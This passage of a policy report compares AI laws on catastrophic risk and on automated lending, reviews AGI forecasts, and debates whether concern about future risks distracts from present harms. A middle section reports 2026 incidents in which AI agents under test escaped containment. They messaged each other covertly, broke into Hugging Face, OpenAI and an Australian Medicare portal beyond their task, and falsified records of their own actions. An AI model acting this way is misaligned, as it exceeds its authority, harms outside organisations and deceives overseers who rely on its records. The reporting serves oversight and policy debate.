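| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety plan; report serious incidents | January 2026 | Attorney general |
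| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |

SB 53 took effect almost two years before the EU's credit-scoring duties are due to begin. It protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but it doesn't let the state stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. A developer that publishes a weak plan and follows it may have complied with the law.

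The New York law puts its new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises many of the state's lenders. The department will therefore handle both kinds of harm, though under separate laws.

### California's laws on decisions about people

AB 1018, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is the California bill closest to Colorado's 2024 law. It would have required developers to test decision tools for bias in areas such as employment, finance and housing, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025). It would also have given people the right to correct and appeal automated decisions. CalMatters (2025) reported that the bill passed the Assembly and two Senate committees in 2025, but Bauer-Kahan postponed it on the last day of the session to allow more talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents. A supporter at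 TechEquity, an advocacy group, blamed "massive industry opposition" in a statement from Bauer-Kahan's office (2025).

The Senate revived the bill in August 2026 and had it ready for a final vote on 30 August, a day before the session ended, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, does not list it among the main AI bills that legislators passed. The bill appears to have failed again, although Wiley's list is not complete.

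Other laws on present harms did pass that summer. SB 947 forbids employers to discipline or dismiss a worker solely because of an automated system's output. If an employer relies mainly on the output, a person must check it against other information, and the worker must get written notice. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025. According to the National Law Review's *California’s AI-in-the-Workplace Legislative Blitz* (2026), the earlier version required notice before the employer used the system, while the new one requires it afterwards. Newsom signed the new version on 30 September despite opposition from the state's chamber of commerce, and it takes effect in July 2027.

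He also signed new rules to protect children from addictive social media features and companion chatbots. The chatbot law lets a child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parent, sue the company. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), only the state can enforce the other AI and privacy bills. In Colorado, a borrower who is refused a loan has no comparable right to sue under SB 26-189.

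Newsom told the Los Angeles Times, in *Reigning In Big Tech* (2026), that there is a "constant tension" between protecting the public and avoiding harm to an industry that brings the state a lot of revenue. Both kinds of law raise this tension, because many companies that build frontier models also sell software to employers and lenders.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. The ban covered both "artificial intelligence models" and "automated decision systems", so it would have blocked SB 53 as well as Colorado's law on lending. General laws that treat AI like any other technology would have remained enforceable. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

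In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened in the order to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. He cited Colorado's law as an example, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination could force AI models to produce false results.

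That argument would have some force against a law that required lenders to approve every group at the same rate regardless of the evidence. Colorado's 2024 law required only reasonable care, and choosing the less discriminatory of two equally accurate lending models doesn't make the predictions less true.

The order also directed officials to look for laws that unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information, an objection a developer could raise against the reports that SB 53 requires. It therefore threatened both kinds of law, though for different reasons. However, the federal law it called for would leave in place state child-safety rules, which address some present harms.

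The 2025 ban would have made both kinds of state law unenforceable, whereas the FRONTIER Act would override only those on catastrophic risk. They differ partly because the ban came with no federal rules, while the FRONTIER Act would replace the state duties it overrides with federal ones. A bill that did the same for lending would need a federal standard on algorithmic discrimination, and the administration has been moving away from one.

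The administration has continued to put pressure on the states. Mondaq's *Legislation Limits AI Use In California Workplace Decisions* (2026) lists its main tools as proposed federal legislation, lawsuits and threats to withhold funds. WilmerHale notes that at the end of September 2026, while Newsom was deciding on the last of California's bills, the heads of leading AI companies were in Washington endorsing a plan that relied on self-regulation.

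### Which laws meet the most resistance

Sherman complained in 2023 that Congress had neglected the later risks for decades. That is still a fair description of Congress, but no longer of the EU or the three states with frontier laws. Their laws require the largest developers to plan for a model that evades control. They don't fund the research Sherman wants, and they don't depend on AI becoming self-aware or on any forecast of when it might. Mortgage applicants in Colorado and Germany are still waiting for the protection that legislators promised in 2024, and those in Colorado will get a weaker version.

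One explanation is that laws on familiar harms bind more businesses. SB 53 places most of its duties on a few very large companies, while Colorado's law applies to almost any lender, landlord, insurer, employer or school that lets software influence its decisions. Each of these groups has a trade association. The 70 opponents of AB 1018 fit this explanation well.

Two California bills are counterexamples to the idea that bills binding fewer companies pass more easily. SB 1047 would have bound very few companies, but large AI developers and investors fiercely opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 947 became law even though it covers employers throughout the state's economy.

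The strength of the duty explains more of these cases. SB 1047 and Colorado's 2024 law concerned very different harms, but both would have made companies responsible for preventing a bad result. Both failed, and the laws that passed in their place mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. Dropping the requirement to give workers advance notice also seems to have helped SB 947. Half a dozen bills from two states are too few to prove the point, and either explanation would predict opposition to AB 1018, which combined a broad scope with a duty to test for bias.

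Organised support also matters. A federation of labour unions sponsored SB 947, and parents' groups campaigned for the laws on children. Fair-housing groups support borrowers who are refused loans, but a borrower who never learns that a model treated her unfairly has no reason to write to her legislator.

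## The 2026 agent incidents and the forecasts of when later risks arrive

The European and state laws on catastrophic risk do not depend on when the danger comes, but Sherman's ranking depends on his claim that it will come after 2050. Forecasts of when AI will match or overtake people bear on that claim, as do events in 2026 in which AI agents did things their developer had not authorised.

### What the forecasters predict

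The best-known forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. None of them gives a date for humanity losing control of AI, and each uses its own definition of the ability it predicts.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. It asks when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines could fully take over every occupation. Grace and colleagues reported the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

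In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute sets a slightly different threshold, which AI meets when it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute surveys a panel of experts as well as superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests.

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, defines general AI with lists of tests. To count as "weakly general", an AI must, among other things, pass for a person in a text conversation, do well on a school-leaver's maths exam and learn an old video game. The "first general AI system" must also answer expert-level questions, solve programming problems and assemble a model car.

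The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes a better programmer than any human engineer and then speeds up AI research.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | What it predicts | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2061 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts survey | The same | 50% by 2060 |
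| 2023 | AI Impacts survey | The same | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts survey | Machines could take over every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| April 2025 | AI Futures Project | AI programs better than the best engineers | 2027, in the scenario |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats top professionals in non-physical work | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
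| July 2026 | Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is defined. The 2023 survey gives one date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and another, 69 years later, for machines being able to do every job, though a machine that could do the first could presumably do the second. The respondents may have been thinking about laws and customs when they considered occupations, or they may not have thought very hard about either question.

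Forecasters also revise their dates as news arrives. The AI Impacts median barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the survey after ChatGPT's release. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when his scenario appeared, but by the end of 2025 he had moved it later, to about 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

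Among the table's forecasts made since 2023, only the one about occupations reaches a 50% chance clearly after 2050. Sherman's date is therefore late by current standards, but not absurdly late, because the institute's experts' median forecast falls right at the edge of his half-century.

### Why a median of 2050 leaves room for 2030

A median date is the point by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster gives an even chance of some advance by 2050, and thinks the chance is the same in every year until it happens. The yearly chance *p* then satisfies

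(1 − *p*)^24 = 0.5, so *p* ≈ 2.8 percent

The chance that the advance comes by 2030 is 1 − 0.5^(4/24), or about 11 percent. By 2035 it is 1 − 0.5^(9/24), or about 23 percent.

Real forecasters give similar answers. In 2023, the AI researchers' median forecast was 24 years away, and they gave a 10 percent chance of arrival within four years.

The institute's median of 2050 assumes that the advance happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Correcting for this gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the same method gives about 8 percent by 2030 and 17 percent by 2035. These figures are approximate, since the two medians may come from different people.

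Even a 17 percent chance within nine years is hard to reconcile with treating the subject as a problem for the second half of the century. Sherman has argued that preparation takes more than a decade. If that is right and preparation starts now, there is roughly a one in six chance that it will finish too late.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a "flag", hidden data that proves it got in. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, and it intended each agent to work alone without internet access.

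According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round both restrictions. They left messages for one another in a software service they all used, found a way onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days.

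The exercises explain much of this behaviour. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Some had no solution. The agents rarely gave up, and nothing in the set-up rewarded them for reporting that a task was broken.

Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercises. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym, and they assumed in their written reasoning that the automatic scorer would also check how they obtained each flag. OpenAI's version did not include that check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

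Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. By then, its agents had moved on to breaking into OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI connected the two incidents the next day and disclosed the link publicly on 21 July.

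In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its own security team had found the activity, but California's attorney general says the company learned of it from Hugging Face. By both accounts, OpenAI noticed only after the break-in at Hugging Face was over.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. An agent left the first such message during training on 12 May, and one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet later that month. In early July the agents' activity brought down the shared service. Rebuilding it happened to erase the messages, but the people in charge of the repair did not know what they meant. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

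OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company had already improved its monitoring using lessons from this incident, so the next incident will be a harder test.

### What the independent reviewers found

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' records at its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose warnings about loss of control Gates had cited.

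METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The reviewers concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. This corrects the impression OpenAI gave in July.

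The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One assigned hundreds of tasks to others. Some ended their own attempts, at the risk of failing, so that the rest could see how the scorer reacted. They also interfered with one another, and OpenAI's account includes a complaint that one group had ignored requests to pause.

Many of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task. Some then declined to take part, but others carried on despite having noted this. One hesitated until another agent posted the word "GO", which it treated as permission.

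The reviewers also looked for deception and found that agents tried to alter the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained small successful falsifications, most of them obvious trials. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the report, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were trying to fool the scorer. This is somewhat reassuring, but people who supervise agents rely on the same kind of records.

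METR details the limits of its review, which covered only 7 to 13 July and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the company's own investigation. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but METR says this hid nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It had to use AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, for much of the reading, so the counts are estimates. The evidence for the break-in does not depend on METR's work, because Hugging Face did its own reconstruction of about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

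### The Medicare portal

The other incident began while an OpenAI agent was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*. The agent was supposed to get the answer from public statistics.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then found a weakness in a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, that let it read non-public files. Like the agents in the July tests, it lacked the usual safeguards of a public model.

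| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identifies the incident | 20 July | By 12 August |
| The affected organisation finds out | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 11 September, from an email OpenAI sent the day before |
| Time until OpenAI knew | 9 days | Up to 54 days |

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of old training and test runs. It waited about four weeks before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

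The case belongs to both categories, present harms and later risks. An agent entered the files of an agency that handles Australians' health claims without authorisation, which privacy and security laws exist to prevent. The agent also exceeded its authority, because nobody had told it to enter the server and its task did not require secrecy or force.

The incident was a mild privacy breach. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or passwords. That assurance comes mainly from the company whose agent was responsible, but no one has published evidence against it. The agent did not access patient records because it was looking for a spending figure, and it might have done so if the question had been about named patients.

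### Pauses, apologies and a lawsuit

After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. The two-week pause covered the latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company also held back its largest planned training run. Its investigators had found that agents in an earlier run probed their surroundings more and more, and that the scoring had rewarded this behaviour.

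Despite the pause, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that California alleges OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes but the run continued for another two hours. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to attack its defences. It resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

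Three weeks later METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked this.

In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company's response to the Medicare breach "was not good enough". He agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

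California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it created a public nuisance and misled consumers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI replied that California is singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations.

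The suit applies old law to a new event. If it succeeds, judges will be treating an escaped agent much as they treat a leaking chemical plant. That would support part of the familiarity claim for a harm that Sherman did not consider familiar.

### How much the incidents prove

The incidents can reasonably be played down. They happened during testing and training, with safeguards reduced. OpenAI later found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same exercises with ChatGPT's standard set-up. The damage was also small. Hugging Face said the only customer content involved was five datasets apparently linked to the tests, and its co-founder Thomas Wolf said in November that the agents had stolen nothing critical, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

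The agents' aims were also narrow. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were also very different from a system that nobody can switch off, since most of the activity on the message board had died away by the end of 13 July, after many of their runs had ended.

Some critics suspected that OpenAI was also advertising. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, called the first announcement a "PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. A company that sells AI for cyber defence does benefit from a reputation for powerful models. But the suspicion is more plausible for July than for the following months, when the company faced subpoenas, a lawsuit and two halts to training.

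The incidents were also rare. OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 cases, not all of which were successful attacks. Out of billions of runs, that is probably fewer than one in a million, even if every agent in the Hugging Face attack is counted separately. But a company that launches billions of runs will see one-in-a-million behaviour thousands of times.

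The Medicare case weakens the argument that these were only hacking tests. OpenAI had told the July agents to break into software, and they broke into the wrong software, but it had told the June agent to look up a statistic. Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped their test environments, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder.

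It is also reasonable to expect trouble in development first, because developers have the newest models there and remove safeguards to see what the models can do. The tests were supposed to contain the agents, but both the containment and the monitoring failed. The damage was small partly because of what the agents were trying to do. Agents that needed something from a hospital's network could have used similar skills there and done more damage.

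Loss of control, as defined here, has already happened, because agents acted against their operators' instructions and the operators did not promptly stop them. It is therefore wrong to say that all loss of control is decades away. The 2026 incidents do not refute the narrower claim that an irreversible loss is decades away. To cause one, agents would have to keep running after people tried to stop them, obtain their own computers and money, and withstand a determined response. In the incidents, agents got access they should not have had and coordinated without permission, which would help with those steps but falls far short of completing them.

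The incidents are weak evidence about whether the forecasts in the table are right. Agents spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist, and it is not obvious that such agents are close to outperforming every professional. But the incidents do undermine the use of those forecasts to predict when AI will become dangerous. The survey questions are about machines that can do every task or every job, while the agent that entered the Medicare portal needed only a question to answer, internet access and enough skill to get past a refusal.

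## Does concern about later risks distract from present harms?

The break-ins by OpenAI's agents gave legislators a new reason to discuss loss of control. Critics responded with an older complaint, that worrying about future machines takes attention away from people whom AI already harms. One of the earliest examples they gave Congress was a refused mortgage.

### The charge

In October 2021, Meredith Broussard, who teaches journalism at New York University, told the House task force on AI that artificial general intelligence was imaginary and that any talk of a robot apocalypse was "a deliberate distraction from the harms that AI systems are causing today" (House Committee on Financial Services, *Beyond I, Robot*, 2022, transcript). As her first example, she said AI was preventing people from getting mortgages, citing disputed figures from The Markup.

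Broussard claimed both that the talk distracts people and that someone intends it to. She offered no evidence of intent, and the hearing itself was a poor example of distraction. The chairman, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, had opened by using a doomsday story to introduce a present harm. He told an old joke about an all-powerful AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and starts killing people because they get in the way. He then compared it to Facebook's software, which he said had killed off rational political debate in pursuit of profit. Members spent the rest of the session on subjects such as biased lending and hiring software, and none of them took up Broussard's remark. Sherman belonged to the task force, but the transcript does not list him as present.

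Haven (2023) made a more careful version of the argument in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, submitted to a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". Haven runs Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI. She accepted that doomsday was a risk but said such scenarios "should not distract Congress" from legislating against current harms. Her main reason was that nobody can prove or disprove a prediction about a superintelligent machine, whereas politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war knew what the weapons did to people. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee similarly called apocalyptic fears exaggerated but would not rule out a catastrophe.

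Part of Haven's argument is now out of date. One of her hypothetical scenarios was a powerful machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure. OpenAI's agents have since found and attacked weaknesses in other organisations' systems, though not in a power grid. Her point about evidence still applies to human extinction, which nobody can observe before it happens.

Other critics argued that attention to later risks benefits technology companies. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes its claim that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender's Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over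 the End-of-Humanity Hype*, accused corporate laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios" and urged the public and regulators not to be misled.

Critics who say that concern about later risks distracts from present harms differ on who is distracted. Readers might worry less about bias after a week of stories about extinction. Legislators might spend their few working days on a bill about later risks instead of one about present harms, and donors or governments might move research money the same way. Any of these could happen without the others. A voter can worry about extinction without worrying less about biased lending, but a committee that spends its only free morning on one can't use it for the other.

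*Nature*'s claim about investment needs separate evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the charge as a formal argument and explains the boom more simply, arguing that ChatGPT attracted investors and also made people more worried. The paper concedes that talk of existential risk could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not exist, and explicitly plays down current harms.

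Sherman comes close to that description in his 2023 speech, where he passed quickly over the present harms. But he is a bad example of someone with a commercial motive, because he had been raising the later risks since 2000.

### What people think after reading about extinction

The best evidence concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

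Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results.

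Participants then rated statements about whether AI could cause each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
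| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because testing many hypotheses at once makes some striking results likely by luck.

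The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not make people less likely to think it could cause immediate harm, and in the first study they made people more likely to think so.

The only sign of distraction is a drop of 0.42 points in the second study's ratings of how serious immediate harms would be. The drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The third study's unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely there. It is not clear why the two studies differ. The second included British participants, and its participants each rated one statement about each kind of risk instead of all of them.

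In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. The question covered only the next ten years, which weakens this result as evidence against Sherman's priorities. Someone who expected existential harm only after 2050 would have called it unlikely but might still have wanted Congress to start work. Participants also rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, even though one could end humanity, which suggests that some did not think hard about scale.

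The experiments have a larger limitation. The charge is about attention, but the survey asked people directly about immediate harms, which reminded anyone who had forgotten them. Participants also read five headlines in one sitting rather than months of coverage. Hoes was appropriately cautious when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

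The experiments count against the claim that concern about later risks distracts individuals from present harms. They leave open how it affects institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention, as the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, goes further than the evidence when it cites the experiments as proof that the charge of distraction "simply is not true".

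Two other studies make it seem less likely that concern about later risks distracts the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public action, whereas harms closer to people's daily lives, such as lost jobs, raise more concern. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that American news outlets gave little coverage to either the safety and failures of AI systems or privacy and security. Stories about dangerous AI therefore probably did not displace coverage of privacy.

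### Legislators and their time

Legislators have few working days and small staffs, so they have to choose which issues to take up. There is little evidence about their choices, and most of it describes what they discussed without showing what they would have discussed if later risks had not come up.

The Senate forum where Haven spoke was one of nine that Schumer organised in late 2023. Others covered work, elections and privacy, and the resulting roadmap hardly mentioned existential risk. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had warned during Schumer's effort that "fear-mongering about future AI harms can distract" from action on present ones. But her more specific complaint was that his office overemphasised audits, which leave under-resourced outsiders to police very rich companies. That is an objection to a weak remedy, and it would apply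 even if the Senate had paid no attention to superintelligence.

State legislatures also seem to have focused on present harms. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by state AI committees with research on how people use computers. Misinformation came up in 44 percent of the reports and 46 percent of the relevant papers, and excessive reliance on AI came up in 27 percent of the reports and 32 percent of the papers. The committees emphasized severe but unlikely scenarios significantly less than the researchers did. The paper acknowledges that counting mentions is a rough measure, but the result is some evidence against the claim that concern about later risks distracts from present harms.

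International meetings are a better example for the critics. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with misuse, unexpected leaps in capability and loss of control, and the fourth covered harms to society, including discrimination. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were already dealing with those harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies are in fact addressing them.

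President Biden's executive order on AI, signed the same week, covered both subjects. It required developers of very large models to report safety tests and directed agencies to act on discrimination, privacy and jobs. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

Researchers could test the charge more directly. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, two of which dealt with journalism and election deepfakes. But it was designed to study the industry's influence and the witnesses' shared ideas about AI, so it can't show whether one subject displaced another. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a collection of more than 1,000 laws and other documents, each scored for how fully it covers 24 kinds of risk. Researchers could use these scores to check whether coverage of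 discrimination fell in the years when coverage of catastrophe rose. That test would miss a lot, because the collection usually leaves out general laws, and someone refused a loan depends mostly on general laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

The recent history of lending law offers little support for the claim that concern about later risks distracts from present harms. Distraction could explain why rules on catastrophic risk have moved ahead of rules on automated lending in Europe and several American states, but there is no evidence of it in two decisions that weakened protections for borrowers. Colorado weakened its law under pressure from business, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau narrowed the federal credit rule because the administration objects to disparate impact.

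The federal privacy bill is a clearer example of competition for time. In September 2026 a privacy specialist listed catastrophic AI risk among the subjects competing with the bill for the few remaining legislative days, though the parties had already split over the bill in June.

### Money

Nobody has published a study that tracks whether money has moved between research on present harms and research on later risks. Some grants suggest that critics of AI did not immediately lose funding. The Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna is director of research, $1 million over three years in 2021. It gave the institute another $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, a few months after prominent scientists and executives had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for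 work that mostly concerned present harms.

These examples prove little. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so a change in priorities could show up later, and the institute might have received even more without the statement. Whether spending on existential risk takes money from present harms also depends on where the money comes from. If a donor would otherwise have spent it on pandemics, no project on biased lending loses funding.

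Sherman's 2023 proposal to reserve 10 percent of all AI research money for work on later risks could have created a conflict with work on present harms. Other research, including research on fair lending, would have to shrink if the money came out of a fixed budget, but not if Congress added new money, as his later bill seems to intend.

### Price's answer to *Nature*

Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that *Nature* made a basic mistake about risk. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. An emergency room, for example, admits many patients who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse.

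His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make seals in the booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk nearer one in 100.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough safety standard for AI. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, so the risk is around one in 10 million per flight. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome such as human extinction from human-level AI, which is 500,000 times the aviation risk. The comparison is loose, since the aviation figure comes from accident records and the 5 percent is a guess about something that has never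 happened. But it shows why Price thinks *Nature* would have needed extraordinary confidence to tell people to stop talking about the danger.

Price considers the objection that if tiny probabilities count whenever the disaster is big enough, anyone can block anything by inventing a sufficiently terrible story. He replies that the probabilities experts claim for AI are far from tiny. This is a fair answer if those experts' estimates are reliable, and he admits that there are major figures on both sides. He adds that those who dismiss the danger bear a heavier burden of proof, because wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously.

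Price's argument works well against *Nature*, which dismissed the fears, but much less well against Haven, who did not dismiss them. His principle is about which dangers people shouldn't ignore, but how Congress should divide a month of hearings also depends on what the hearings could achieve. Haven thought engineers could not yet work on the problem of uncontrollable AI, whereas Congress already had good models for laws against present harms. Price acknowledges that time and money are limited, but concludes that researchers should study both kinds of risk together instead of splitting into rival camps. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article in Time, Brauner and Chan (2023) likewise argued that taking doomsday seriously is no reason to stop discussing present harms.

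### The charge in reverse

If attention is limited, concern about moderate harms could also distract from severe ones. Sherman's complaint about AI companies' safety research is a charge of this kind. If the severe danger is real, Price's asymmetry makes this charge more serious than the charge that later risks distract from present harms, because a legislature that neglects lending can partly repair the harm later.

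The claim that concern about present harms distracts from later risks also needs evidence that attention moves from one to the other. The state committee reports show that severe risks got less attention, but not that attention to bias was the reason. Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, is stronger evidence. One of his objections was that the bill did not take into account whether a system made critical decisions about people. He had other objections, so this one may not have been decisive.

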